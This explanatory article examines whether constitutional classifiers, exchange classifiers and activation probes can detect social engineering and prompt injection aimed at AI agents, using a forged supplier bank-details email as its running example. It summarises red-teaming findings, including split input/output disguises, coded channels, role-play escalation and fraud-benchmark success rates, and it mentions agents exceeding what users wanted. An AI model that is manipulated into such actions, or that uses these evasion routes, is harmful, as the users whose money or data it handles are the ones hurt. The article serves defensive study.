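# Constitutional classifiers for detecting manipulation and social engineering of AI systems

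## What it means to manipulate an AI system, and what a constitutional classifier does

A constitutional classifier is a detector that runs alongside an AI model, checks its inputs and outputs, and flags exchanges that fall under a set of written rules. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, introduced the method in early 2025 to stop people from extracting weapons knowledge from a chatbot. Since then, AI systems have begun to read email, browse the web and make payments for their users, and people try to deceive or pressure these systems into acting against the users' interests. It is still unclear how well constitutional classifiers can detect such attempts.

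An AI assistant that handles email for a small company's bookkeeper might receive a short, polite message that claims to come from the finance department and asks for a change to a supplier's bank details. The message contains no hidden text, no code and no order to an AI to drop its instructions, and real finance departments send messages just like it. If the message is fraudulent and the assistant makes the change, the next payment to the supplier will go to a thief.

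Anthropic trained the constitutional classifiers described in its published papers to block content about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and the email contains no such content. Any claim about how these classifiers handle manipulation is therefore partly an inference from how they handled people seeking weapons information.

### Deception, pressure and odd-looking text

Manipulating an AI system means deceiving or pressuring it into acting against its rules or its user's wishes. Social engineering is manipulation that relies on the methods fraudsters use on people, such as false authority, invented urgency or a plausible cover story. The term "social engineering" comes from work on the security of people. *Beyond Data Privacy* (2025) defines it as psychological manipulation that gets people to give up information, credentials or access to their devices, as in phishing.

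A technical attack pattern is an attack recognisable by its form, such as encoded text, hidden text, or a stock phrase meant to override the model's instructions. Software can often look for these patterns without understanding what the message is about, but the bookkeeper's email contains none of them.

Damianakis and Psounis (2026), in *SoK*, make much the same distinction. They classify attacks by how the attacker constructs the text, and they separate social engineering from obfuscation and from text made to look as if it came from a more trusted source. When they mapped thousands of records from public datasets onto their scheme, they found that most attacks combine several techniques. This makes test results harder to interpret, because a detector that stops a message containing both a cover story and an encoded passage may have reacted only to the encoding.

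There is some evidence that a model's resistance to social engineering is separate from its resistance to technical attacks. *SEA* (He, Han and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of 320 simulated fraud tasks in which a language model plays the fraudster and messages an AI agent over many turns. An attack succeeds only if the agent, through its own actions, loses money or leaks sensitive information. On the Chinese-language tasks, the fraudster succeeded in 16.9% to 84.3% of cases, depending on which of eleven models ran the agent. Adding override text to the fraudster's messages raised the success rate against OpenAI's GPT-5.4 from 18.1% to 68.8%, but lowered it against Anthropic's Opus 4.6 from 35.0% to 15.6%, perhaps because the text gave the fraud away. He and colleagues interpret the mixed pattern as a sign that resisting social engineering and resisting technical attacks are independent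 abilities. Tests of eleven models against a single attacker model are limited evidence for full independence, but it is hard to see how one general ability to resist attacks would produce both results.

False authority also seems to have an effect of its own on AI agents. *When Bots Take the Bait* (2026) compared deceptive web pages containing words that signalled authority to the same pages without those words. Removing the words reduced average attack success by 14.3%, so the attacks kept most of their effectiveness.

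### The user who persuades and the third party who plants

Attackers manipulate a model in two ways. In a jailbreak, a user writes a prompt that gets the model to produce what its rules forbid. In a prompt injection, a third party places instructions in a web page, email or file to redirect an AI agent, and the user is usually the victim. The bookkeeper's email, if fraudulent, is a prompt injection that works by social engineering.

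Others use these terms more loosely. Damianakis and Psounis also count "direct" injections, which users type in themselves, for instance to make a shop's support bot recommend a competitor. They say a jailbreak attacks the model's safety training, an injection overrides an instruction the model should trust, and some attacks do both. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* calls every prompt injection a type of social engineering, and its later *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) argues that the most effective real-world injections increasingly resemble social engineering. The narrower definitions are more useful for judging detectors because they separate how an attack reaches the model from the technique it uses.

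The route matters because it changes the evidence a detector can use. A jailbreak aimed at weapons information must produce that information, which is recognisable whatever story led up to it. But the fraudulent email produces a new number in a bank-details field, just as an honest request would.

Developers' principle for such cases is that the model should rank the developer's rules above the user's requests, and both above the contents of emails and web pages. Nothing from a lower source may override a higher one, however official it sounds. So the email cannot override the bookkeeper's instructions. But she asked the assistant to deal with her mail, which means acting on some of the requests in it, and whether she would want this one carried out depends on who sent it.

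Suspicion alone does not solve the problem either. *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a study of AI agents under attack, describes a case in which two agents refused to comply with a manipulative email. The study counts the refusals as correct but criticizes the agents' reasoning. Neither agent seriously considered that the claim might be genuine, and they tried to confirm the sender's identity through the same account that an attacker might have taken over. With the same reasoning, they would also have refused a legitimate request.

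### Scores, thresholds and two kinds of error

A classifier reads all or part of an exchange and returns a score that estimates how likely the exchange is to belong to the class it is built to detect. The operator chooses a threshold, and the system flags any exchange that scores above it. How to respond to a flag is a separate decision. The system may block the exchange, pass it to a more resource-intensive check or ask the user. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) described the first constitutional classifiers, which stopped the model's reply partway through if the score rose above the threshold.

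Two things can go wrong. A false positive is a flag on a harmless exchange, and a false negative is a harmful exchange that gets no flag. The false positive rate is the share of harmless exchanges that the classifier flags. Moving the threshold trades one error for the other. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an assistant handles 100,000 emails a month and that 100 of them are manipulative:

| Threshold | Manipulative emails flagged | Manipulative emails missed | Harmless emails flagged | False positive rate |
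|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 60 | 40 | about 100 | 0.1% |
| 0.5 | 90 | 10 | about 2,000 | 2% |

The lower threshold catches 30 more frauds and raises about 1,900 more false alarms. Because manipulative messages are rare, even a false positive rate of 2% means that only one flag in 23 is a real attack. A bookkeeper who has to look at every flag may well stop looking closely.

Developers therefore tend to decide first how many false alarms they will accept, since a detection rate is hard to interpret without the false positive rate. Sharma and colleagues capped the false positive rate and then picked the thresholds that caught the most jailbreaks under that cap. For the next generation of the system, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) set the thresholds of its first test systems so that each would refuse 0.1% of conversations in a public collection of chatbot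 logs.

Refusal rates varied widely between versions of the first system. Sharma and colleagues red-teamed an early prototype, meaning that participants were authorised to attack it to find its weaknesses. None found a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that works on most forbidden questions in a domain, but the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Anthropic's chat service. A later version raised the refusal rate by only 0.38 percentage points over the unguarded model. The developers had changed the rules and the training as well as the thresholds, so the difference is not due to thresholds alone.

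The attack success rate is the share of attacks that succeed. It measures the whole system, not just the classifier, because an attack that gets past the classifier can still fail if the guarded model (the model the classifier protects) refuses to comply. The rate also means little without the number of attempts allowed. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success and attempts are independent, an attacker with 100 attempts has a 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%, chance of succeeding at least once.

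Real attackers are often adaptive, meaning they change an attack after seeing how the defence responds. A test on a fixed list of old attacks cannot measure how well a defence withstands them. Cunningham and colleagues assume that attackers will find ways around defences that once worked, and their own further testing found two classes of attack that got past the first-generation classifiers.

### The written rules, and what they leave out

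The "constitution" in a constitutional classifier is a set of written rules that lists permitted and restricted content. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a plain-language summary of the research, gives the example of allowing recipes for mustard but not for mustard gas. A language model generates example conversations from these rules, and the classifier learns from the examples. Anthropic also uses "constitution" for a different document, which describes how the company wants Claude to behave and why.

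Because the examples come from the rules, the classifier learns the distinctions in the rules. Sharma and colleagues published the constitution behind one of their systems, which restricts content about chemical weapons. The permitted half covers harmless topics such as cooking lessons and study techniques, but it also lists harmful requests unrelated to chemistry, such as "Creating a phishing scam", so that the classifier learns not to flag them.

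This is a sensible way to build a narrow detector, but it also trains the classifier not to flag requests for scams. Asking a model for a scam is different from trying to scam the model itself, but the rules give no grounds for flagging either. The classifier should give the bookkeeper's email a low score, which would be correct under those rules.

The red-teaming of the weapons classifiers is still relevant evidence. Participants used role-play and gradually escalating conversations, which are forms of deception and pressure, and the defence largely held. So a classifier can work despite a cover story when the story leads to content it was trained to detect. The results do not show what it would do when the content is ordinary and only the story is false.

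The method allows for a constitution about manipulation, and Sharma and colleagues present the ease of rewriting the rules for new threats as one of its main advantages. Yet no published constitution appears to be about deception or pressure directed at the guarded model. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a constitutional classifier that anyone can download, has rules that cover much more than weapons. They restrict "social engineering" by name, but as something users should not get help with. *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026) comes closer. It describes a separate, detailed constitution for each category of bad conversation, including goal hijacking, which it explains as jailbreak techniques. But a jailbreak technique can be purely technical, and the paper illustrates its format with the harassment category instead.

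*AgentWatcher* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest published rules for prompt injection. The first rule counts any text in untrusted content as an injection if it instructs the agent and diverts it from its original task. The second exempts harmless instructions that the agent needs for that task. A monitor model consults the rules each time it makes a judgement, so AgentWatcher is related to constitutional classifiers but isn't one itself. On AgentDojo, a standard test for agents that use tools, AgentWatcher cut the attack success rate from 22% to 1% or less, though the attacks in that test were fixed and gave the agent explicit orders.

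These rules would be hard to apply to the bookkeeper's email. Updating supplier records is part of her ordinary work, so the request doesn't interfere with the task she set. Wang and colleagues suggest that users can add rules, for example that instructions in Alice's email are harmless if the user asked the agent to read Alice's email. That works as long as the email really is from Alice. A similar rule for the finance department would also exempt an impostor who passed for the department. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that harmless instructions can be "inherently difficult to distinguish" from malicious ones.

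### Where to put the defence

Some argue that a separate classifier should detect manipulation, because developers can train, test and update it without changing the guarded model. Others favour in-model defence, which means training the guarded model itself to recognise and resist deception. Supporters of containment expect some deception to succeed, so they put limits on the agent's actions that hold even after someone has fooled it.

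Companies combine these defenses. OpenAI lists model training, automated monitoring and user confirmation among its protections against prompt injection, so the disagreement is about which layer to rely on most. In the bookkeeper's case, a classifier would have to flag the email, and a trained model would have to treat it as suspicious. Even if both failed, containment could hold back the new bank details until she had phoned the supplier.

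## The case for a separate classifier: training a detector from written rules

A separate classifier is useful largely because it is easier to maintain. If the guarded model's own training has a weakness, the developer has to retrain a large model that does many other jobs, which may make it worse at them. With a detector, the developer can rewrite a rule, generate new examples and retrain only the detector. Sharma and colleagues consider it a practical advantage that their classifiers need no change to the guarded model's training. A detector can also specialise in one task, so a small model may be enough. In their later system, classifiers built from Claude 3.5 Haiku guard the larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

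The researchers tried two alternatives to training a separate classifier. In preliminary experiments, they trained a model on attacks that had worked, but its resistance did not reliably carry over to new settings, such as from text to code. They mention this result only in passing, so it is weak evidence against building the defence into the model itself. They also tried prompted classifiers, which are ordinary language models instructed to judge an exchange. Adding worked examples to the prompt improved the results, but a smaller model trained for the task still did better.

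Written rules make a detector easier to inspect, because anyone can read what it is supposed to flag. But the detector may not follow those rules. It is a neural network trained on examples generated from them, and if the word "accelerant" appears only in examples of requests about arson, the network may learn to flag the word itself. Testing might reveal such a mistake, but reading the rules won't.

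The claim that developers can adapt the rules quickly has better support. Sharma and colleagues used the same method for a broad set of weapons rules and then for a separate set about chemical weapons. *HaloGuard 1.0* applies it to 29 harmful subjects, from violence to copyright infringement. In *BARRED*, Mazza and Levi (2026) generated training data for a range of custom policies and report that small models trained on it consistently beat large commercial ones. These studies cover many topics, but they are weak evidence about rules whose violation does not show in the text.

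Supporters present the classifier as a partial defence. In its plain-language summary, Anthropic recommends using it alongside other defences, and Sharma and colleagues compare the layers to slices of Swiss cheese, each with holes in different places.

### From rules to training examples

The procedure uses both the restricted and permitted lists in the constitution. In the chemical-weapons system, the permitted list consists of harmless chemistry, harmful requests unrelated to chemistry, and everyday requests.

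Sharma and colleagues give the lists to a "helpful-only" model, a language model trained to help with requests but not to refuse dangerous ones. The model writes questions across all the categories, with harmful and harmless answers to each. An ordinary assistant would do this badly. *Granite.Trust Policy Tools* (2026) explains that simply asking a model for "unsafe" examples produces text that reflects the model's own safety training instead of the developer's policy. Many of the examples also turn out harmless, and training on those leads to over-refusal.

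Even a helpful-only model sometimes refuses, so another language model removes the refusals from the examples. Otherwise, the training set would contain polite refusals labeled "harmful", and the classifier could learn to flag them.

Each of these examples gets its label from the category used to generate it, so nobody has to label them by hand. This is fast, but the generating model's mistakes can end up in the training set. Mazza and Levi try to catch these by having several models debate whether each label is correct. They also divide the policy's subject into dimensions so that the examples cover all of it. In their tests, effective training depended on both steps.

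The developers then create more examples by translating and paraphrasing the existing ones, varying the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions to the model) and rewriting the text in the style of known jailbreaks, sometimes making several changes at once. Each new example should keep its original label because the meaning hasn't changed. A request for weapons information, for instance, is still one when it is written in French or placed inside a short story. Sharma and colleagues found that more kinds of changes, larger classifiers and more training data generally improved detection at a fixed false positive rate.

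Generated text tends to be tidier than what people write, so a classifier trained on it may learn the generator's habits instead of the policy. HaloGuard therefore models both its harmful and harmless examples on the length, tone and vocabulary of real prompts, so that style alone cannot reveal the label.

Automated red-teaming adds attacks that the rules alone might not produce. Sharma and colleagues gave a helpful-only model descriptions of known jailbreak techniques and had it write new attacks, including long conversations. Many of these drew a harmful-looking reply that did not answer the original question, and training on them made the classifier worse. They therefore compared each reply with a helpful-only model's answer to the same question and kept the attack only if the two overlapped enough. They balanced these with about as many harmless questions on dangerous subjects, such as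 whether international law bans chemical weapons. The attacks and harmless questions together usually made up less than 2% of the training examples.

The later chemical-weapons system was trained without these supposedly harmless questions because they were too close to the restricted categories and made the training data noisier. Near misses are useful only when the rules make clear whether they are harmless or restricted. Otherwise they do harm, which is a serious difficulty when the rules concern manipulation.

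The last ingredient is a pool of ordinary harmless text, which Sharma and colleagues got from external contractors rather than from customer conversations. The classifier learns from it what most traffic looks like, which helps reduce false positives.

### What the permitted rules contribute

Sharma and colleagues found that training their classifiers on examples generated from the permitted rules, in addition to a fixed pool of harmless text, improved robustness by more than 40%. For comparison, they retrained the classifiers with the pool but without those examples.

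Training on examples of harmless content helps a classifier catch more attacks because it teaches the classifier to give such content low scores, which allows a lower threshold. If a classifier gives high scores to harmless questions about cleaning products, the developer has to raise the threshold to keep false positives under the cap, and some real attacks then score too low to be flagged.

Sharma and colleagues also removed the three permitted groups one at a time. Performance fell each time, especially for the classifier that reads replies, and no single group mattered most for both classifiers. Without the harmful requests outside chemistry, for instance, a classifier could learn that anything alarming counts as a chemical weapon. When an early version flagged too many harmless requests of one kind, the developers added a category for them to the permitted list and trained again.

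HaloGuard takes the idea further by pairing the examples. For each harmful subcategory, it lists the words shared with legitimate requests and the legitimate uses most easily confused with it, such as fire investigation for arson. The generating model then writes each harmful prompt together with a harmless one that has the same subject and vocabulary but a different intent. Of about 1.26 million prompts in the finished collection, 35% are harmful, 48% are harmless but close to a boundary, and 17% are ordinary. The evidence for the design comes from the company that sells the idea, and its overall benchmark scores do not show how much the pairing contributed.

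### The input classifier

The first-generation system has one classifier for the user's input and another for the model's reply. The input classifier receives a template that describes what counts as harmful, includes the whole input, and stops partway through a sentence that should end with a verdict. Its score is the probability it assigns to the "harmful" ending.

Sharma and colleagues found that this sentence-completion design worked better than a value head, a small extra layer that turns a language model's internal state into a number. They suggest that completing a sentence stays close to the text prediction the model learned during pretraining, and that the template helps by stating the task. A value head adds new parameters that have to be learned from the classifier's much smaller training set.

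Classifiers trained from a model with only pretraining did better than those trained from a finished assistant. An assistant already has a broad notion of what is harmful, which can conflict with a narrow constitution. Starting from a helpful-only model also gave worse results, even though that kind of model is best for writing the training examples.

The input classifier looks mostly for weapons content, however the user presents it. The template warns about fiction and substituted words only because they may hide such content. The developers also train the classifier to block attempts to set up a code with the guarded model, whatever the coded message is about, because the classifier that reads replies cannot see the input and could not interpret a reply in code. This rule applies to how a user asks rather than to the subject, but it addresses a technical attack pattern. The system has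 no comparable rule against claiming a false identity or inventing an emergency.

### The output classifier and its loss

The output classifier has to work while the guarded model is still writing a reply, because chat services show text as the model generates it and waiting for the full reply would delay users. The classifier produces a new score after every token (a word or part of a word), and the system stops the reply if a score exceeds the threshold. Sharma and colleagues use a value head here, despite its weaker performance, because it makes this continuous scoring simpler to build.

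Each score is an estimate, from the text so far, of whether the complete reply will be harmful. Training uses complete replies of length T, each with a label y, which is 1 for a harmful reply and 0 for a harmless one. If pₖ is the score after the first k tokens, the loss for one reply is

L = λ · L_NTP + Σ BCE(y, pₖ), summed over k = 1, …, T

where

BCE(y, p) = −[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)].

Training adjusts the classifier to reduce this loss. Binary cross-entropy (BCE) is the penalty for a wrong score, and it grows steeply when the classifier is confidently wrong. The sum applies this penalty at every prefix, or opening stretch of the reply, so recognising a harmful reply early lowers the loss. L_NTP is the usual penalty for failing to predict the next token. It acts as a regulariser, which helps keep the classifier from fitting its training examples too closely, and λ sets its weight.

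There are two ways to define pₖ. The simpler one passes the value head's raw output zₖ through the sigmoid function σ, which maps any number to one between 0 and 1, so that pₖ = σ(zₖ). A low score can then follow a high one. In use, however, the first score above the threshold ends the reply, so no later text can bring the score back down. A brief false alarm therefore does as much damage as a lasting one.

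The cumulative maximum builds this into the training. It replaces each score with the highest one so far:

pₖ = max(σ(z₁), …, σ(zₖ)).

Take a harmless reply of four tokens, with invented scores:

| Token | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Total BCE penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct score | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.62 | 0.08 | 1.21 |
| Highest score so far | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 2.09 |

With a threshold of 0.5, the system would stop the reply at the third token. The direct version penalises that mistake once, while the cumulative maximum penalises it again at every later token, so an early false alarm in a reply of several hundred tokens adds up to a very large penalty. In a harmful reply, once a dangerous passage has raised the score, the classifier is no longer penalised for giving low scores to the harmless sentences that follow.

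Training with the maximum from the start can be unstable, because only the token with the highest score receives a correction. Sharma and colleagues therefore blend the two versions:

pₖ = (1 − ω) · σ(zₖ) + ω · max(σ(z₁), …, σ(zₖ)).

The weight ω rises steadily from 0 to 1 over the first three-quarters of training, so the classifier first learns from every token and then adapts to how the system will use it.

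Stopping a reply partway also carries the risk of stopping it too late. Sharma and colleagues examined 10,000 replies to jailbreak attempts and cut short each one that the output classifier flagged, ending it at the token where the alarm went off. Another language model judged 117 of the shortened replies, or 1.17% of all the attempts, to be harmful already. In the first red-teaming programme, a fault in the surrounding software also let through up to 128 more tokens after an alarm, which made one report look like a universal jailbreak until the developers found the fault.

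Such a classifier has many chances to detect a problem in a long reply, but it may have very few when an agent takes an action. When the bookkeeper's assistant changes a supplier's bank details, the output that matters is a single account number, and the classifier has to stop the change before the accounting software carries it out.

### Rules for manipulation: an illustration

To put the bookkeeper's email through the same procedure, a developer would first write rules. The table pairs three restricted rules with three permitted ones, and each pair forms a near miss. The rules are invented for illustration and do not come from any published constitution.

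| Restricted | Permitted | What separates the two |
|---|---|---|
| A sender claims a role they do not hold to get the agent to act | A manager with real authority urgently asks the agent to pay an invoice today | Whether the sender holds the role |
| A sender invents a deadline so that the agent skips a check | A supplier mentions a real deadline and accepts the usual checks | Whether the deadline is real, and whether the message discourages checking |
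| A sender gives a false reason for directing money, data or access to someone the user did not choose | A supplier that has changed banks asks the agent to update its record | Whether the reason is true |

Of the differences in the right-hand column, a classifier could learn to recognise pressure to skip a check, because it can appear in the text. The others are facts about the world that the text may not reveal. A manager's urgent request and an impostor's copy of it may use exactly the same words.

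More detailed rules would help with some cases. *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation*, from Cisco's AI security group, describes constitutions with hundreds of lines that settle borderline cases. When models from different companies disagree about a conversation, the developers treat the disagreement as a gap in the rules and write a ruling to fill it. For non-violent crime, three people working from the same constitution disagreed on intent in about 301 of every 1,000 conversations, while three language models disagreed in about 84. A developer could use the same process to decide, say, whether a supplier who threatens to stop deliveries is applying pressure or describing a consequence. But labellers can agree and still be wrong. Three models that read the same email may all give the same wrong answer because they all lack the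 same fact about who sent it.

### Which steps carry over

The generating model could follow these rules without much trouble. It would write a fraudulent email and an honest twin, and a developer could give them opposite labels. The difficulty appears when a classifier has to learn from them. Suppose a given text appears many times in the training set and a share r of those copies carries the label "manipulative". Their average penalty is

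−[r log p + (1 − r) log(1 − p)],

which is smallest when p = r. If every fraud has one honest twin with identical wording, r is one half, and the best possible score for both is 0.5. Any threshold will then flag both emails or neither.

Generated twins would seldom match word for word, which could hide the problem. A model told to write a fraudulent message may make it slightly more insistent than the honest version, even when the rules don't call for it. The classifier could then separate the twins very well in a test on generated data, but on real mail it would flag impatient managers and miss fraudsters who don't sound insistent. This is less of a risk with weapons examples, because the classifier can learn to recognize the dangerous information itself.

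Removing refusals should also be reconsidered for manipulation data. In the weapons data, a refusal is a failed attempt to write a harmful answer. But an email agent that declines a request or asks the bookkeeper about it may be responding correctly to a manipulative message, and the message should keep its label. The Cisco constitutions can record this because they label intent (an attempt to cause or obtain harm) separately from harmful content, judging both over the whole conversation. A refused attempt has intent without content. The scheme also covers harmful material that reaches an innocent user through a document or a tool, as happens to the bookkeeper in a prompt injection.

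Translation should leave a manipulative message manipulative. Paraphrasing is less safe, because tone can be part of what makes a message coercive. Softening a threat may turn it into an ordinary reminder, and rewording a polite request may add pressure. The developer would therefore have to check the labels again after paraphrasing. Mazza and Levi's debating models could do some of this checking, as long as the correct label can be determined from the text.

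Automated red-teaming also works for manipulation if developers measure success differently. They can check a reply about weapons against a reference answer, but with an email agent they have to check its actions, as He and colleagues did in their fraud simulation. This requires a working imitation of the mailbox and the accounting system, which is harder to build than a list of questions.

Harmless text would become more important and harder to get. A general pool of chatbot questions contains few genuine notices of changed bank details. *Prompt Injection Detection for Email Agents Through Attack Chain Modeling* (2026) suggests what happens when training lacks such cases. Among the false alarms it analyzed from one harmless test set, the largest groups were ordinary technical instructions, at 30%, and ordinary discussion of security or software platforms, at 26%. It concludes that detectors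 need harmless near misses in both training and testing. Companies have plenty of honest mail about payments, but it is confidential and may be mixed with frauds that nobody has noticed.

The two classifiers could stay much as they are, although the output classifier would have less evidence to use. Its loss can reward early recognition only if something in the reply distinguishes a forged request from a real one. Classifiers that judge the reply together with the conversation would at least have the request as evidence too.

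### Giving the detector more context

If an email alone does not determine its label, a developer can train the detector on additional context, such as the user's task, as several recent detectors do. Jia, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AlignSentinel*, point out that many detectors treat any instruction in outside content as an attack. Such detectors would flag a grammar tool's recommendation to use the active voice, even when the user has asked for help with grammar. Their own detector uses the guarded model's attention patterns to assign one of three labels: instructions that conflict with the intended task, instructions that fit it, or no instructions. It caught more attacks than a version that only separated attacks from everything else. They attribute this to the extra label, which helps the detector distinguish conflicting instructions from fitting ones with similar wording.

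This helps the bookkeeper, whose assistant would stop treating every request in her mail as hostile. But the suspicious email still gets through, because its request fits the task she gave the assistant.

Liu, Ma and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Robust Context-Aware Detection of Malicious Instructions in Text*, build the user's request into the training data. One call to a language model writes a harmless document, another writes requests that a user might make about it, and a third writes the attackers' goals. Software inserts each goal at a random place in the document and pairs every altered document with every request. The detector then judges each sentence by its own meaning and by how much it changes the meaning of the request and document taken together. Formally, if φ turns text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, q is the request and s the document, the contextual part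 of the representation of sentence sⱼ is

φ(q, s) − φ(q, s without sⱼ).

A sentence that looks normal on its own can stand out here if it doesn't fit the surrounding text, as with an order to transfer money in the middle of a hotel review. The approach is less suited to the bookkeeper's email, because a request about bank details is normal in mail from a finance department. The labels have a similar limit. Liu and colleagues label every inserted sentence as malicious, whichever request it accompanies, so their procedure doesn't deliberately produce examples in which the same sentence is honest in one case and dishonest in another.

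A detector can also look at what the agent is about to do. Wang and colleagues' AgentWatcher, the rule-based monitor for prompt injection, first finds the passages that most influenced the agent's planned action. It then examines them alongside the action itself and a short summary of the user's task, which can expose a mismatch, such as a payment the user never mentioned. *Prompt Injection Detection for Email Agents Through Attack Chain Modeling* recommends that future datasets record the agent's action, the recipient and the content sent. The wording of a message is not enough to detect these attacks reliably. Of the sampled errors that paper reports in predicting which attacks would fully succeed, 44% were missed attacks that imitated normal conversation, especially meeting confirmations that looked like routine scheduling.

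None of this shows whether the finance department really sent the email. A developer could add a separate field for that, recording, for example, whether the mail system had verified the address and whether the department had written from it before. The generating model could then write pairs of examples that differ only in this field, so the difference in labels would depend on information in the classifier's input. This would help against a stranger using a new address, but not against a thief who had broken into a real finance account, because every field would then look right. Where the field is enough to decide the case, a simple rule in the accounting software could hold back the change just as well without a trained classifier.

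## Classifiers that read the whole exchange and the model's internal activity

Anthropic's first constitutional classifiers also lacked context, because the input classifier and the output classifier each read only half of the exchange. In January 2026, Cunningham and colleagues reported that testers had exploited this gap. Some attacks made the input look harmless on its own, and others did the same with the reply. The harm was easier to recognise when a classifier read both together.

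Such disguises tend to worsen the answers an attacker gets, because the guarded model has to work through them too. Claude Opus 4 normally scored 74.2% on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, but its score fell to 49% under one attack and 32.3% under another. Cunningham and colleagues found this difference worrying. If some disguises damage the model's abilities much less than others, attackers can probably find new ones that do even less damage.

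### Why manipulation needs the context at least as much

An action that an AI has been manipulated into taking may contain nothing recognisably dangerous, unlike an answer about weapons. A classifier that read only the output of the bookkeeper's assistant would find just an account number, and one that read only the input could not detect whether the assistant had checked the request or simply obeyed.

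Deception that builds up over several messages is even harder to judge in pieces. The simulated fraudsters in He and colleagues' benchmark talk to the agent over many turns. Suppose a sender first writes as a supplier's clerk and four messages later as the company's head of finance, or brings the deadline forward whenever the agent proposes a check. Each message could be honest on its own, but together they contradict each other. Such contradictions are among the few signs of deception that text can contain, and a classifier needs the whole conversation to find them.

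A classifier that reads the whole exchange still lacks any facts that nobody wrote down. If the fraudster sends one email and the assistant obeys it, the exchange contains little more than the email.

### The exchange classifier

An exchange classifier judges the model's reply together with the conversation that led to it. It first reads the user's prompt alone, then reads the reply in batches of tokens as the guarded model writes it. The system stores the computation for text the classifier has already read, so the classifier doesn't have to reprocess that text with every batch.

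Cunningham and colleagues gave an ordinary input classifier the model's reply as well as the prompt, and found that it worked without special training. They also dropped the separate output classifier to keep the system simple, although a developer could run both.

Red-teamers found serious weaknesses in the exchange classifier less than half as often per query as in the older design. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because the exchange classifier guarded Claude Opus 4 and the older pair guarded Claude Sonnet 3.7. Cunningham and colleagues expect this to matter little, since earlier work suggested that a system's robustness depends mainly on its classifiers. The new design needed about 50% more computation because it used a model the size of Claude 3.5 Haiku to read every reply, while the old design used a smaller one.

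### Escalating instead of refusing

A cascade reduces the compute needed. A classifier that uses little compute screens every exchange and passes the suspicious ones to a classifier that uses more, which decides whether to refuse. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* compares this to referring a request to a manager. A false alarm at the first stage only triggers a second reading, which the user never notices, so the developer can set a low threshold there and accept many false alarms.

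In the first cascade that Cunningham and colleagues built, the second stage was a classifier trained from Claude Haiku 4.5, and the first was a model about a third as expensive. They set the first threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of attacks from internal red-teaming, which sent about 10% of traffic to the second stage. If c₁ and c₂ are the costs of the two stages and e is the share of traffic escalated, the average cost of an exchange is

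c₁ + e · c₂ = 1/3 + 0.10 × 1 ≈ 0.43,

measured in units of the second stage's cost. The first stage accounts for about 77% of this total, because it reads everything. Any further saving therefore had to come mainly from a cheaper first stage.

The second stage of a cascade checks only what the first stage flags, so it can withdraw both false alarms and correct flags but can't catch anything the first stage missed. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports error rates for a cascade that checks a coding agent's actions. The first stage wrongly blocked 8.5% of 10,000 real actions by Anthropic employees' agents, and it missed 6.6% of a separate set of dangerous actions in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. Adding the second stage cut wrongful blocks to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%. The miss rates are rough because the dangerous set contained only 52 actions,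 but both changes are in the expected direction.

Google DeepMind uses a different cascade, which Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) describe in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*. The first stage clears everything that scores below a lower threshold and flags everything above an upper one, and a language model judges only the cases in between. They found that sending about 8% of cases to the language model gave a lower error rate than using either stage alone, although the error bars were wide. This design uses less compute on obvious attacks than Anthropic's cascade, but Anthropic's second stage can overrule the first even when the first is wrong with high confidence.

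### A probe on the guarded model's activations

The first stage becomes very cheap if it reuses work that the guarded model has already done. For each token, every layer of the model produces a long list of numbers called activations. The model needs them to choose its next word and otherwise has no use for them. A probe is a small classifier that reads these numbers. Cunningham and colleagues use a linear probe, which multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds up the results:

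zₜ = Wᵀψₜ + b, and pₜ = σ(zₜ).

Here ψₜ is a single list of the activations for token t from all layers, W contains the weights, b is a constant, and σ is the same sigmoid function as before. The raw score zₜ is called a logit, and a positive logit means the probability of harm is above one half.

For a model with 46 layers of 4,096 numbers each, this takes about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion operations, about 20,000 times as many. This saving requires access to the guarded model's activations, which in practice is limited to its developer or a company that runs an open model itself.

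On about 7,000 stored exchanges from red-teaming, a probe on all layers let through about 1.4% of attacks, and probes on fewer layers let through more. None of the people who wrote those attacks had contributed to the training data. However, the exchanges were a fixed collection, so the test did not include attackers adapting to the probe.

Scores for single tokens are noisy, and one stray high score could stop a harmless reply. During training, Cunningham and colleagues therefore average each logit with the 15 before it:

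z̄ₜ = (zₜ + zₜ₋₁ + … + zₜ₋₁₅) / 16.

If 15 tokens score −3 and one scores 10, the average is about −2.2, well below the threshold for an alarm. A passage whose tokens all score 3 averages 3. Windows of about 16 tokens worked best, and much shorter or longer ones let more attacks through.

In use, the system replaces this average with an exponential moving average, sₜ = α · zₜ + (1 − α) · sₜ₋₁, where α sets how quickly old scores fade. This smooths the scores in a similar way, and the system needs to store only one number between tokens.

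### A loss that spares harmless openings

Each training exchange has a single label, but the probe has to score every token. Suppose two exchanges begin with the same harmless paragraph and only one later turns harmful. The ordinary loss is lowest when the probe gives the shared paragraph a 0.5 probability of being harmful, but the right score is close to zero because the paragraph is harmless in both exchanges.

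Cunningham and colleagues avoid this by giving more weight to the places where the probe's score is high:

L = Σ wₜ · BCE(y, σ(z̄ₜ)), with wₜ = exp(z̄ₜ/τ) / Σₛ exp(z̄ₛ/τ).

Both sums run over all the windows in the exchange. BCE is the same penalty for a wrong score as in the first-generation output classifier. The weights come from a softmax, which turns any list of scores into positive weights that add up to 1. A low temperature τ puts nearly all the weight on the highest score, and raising it brings the weights closer to equal. The probe's developers set τ to 1.

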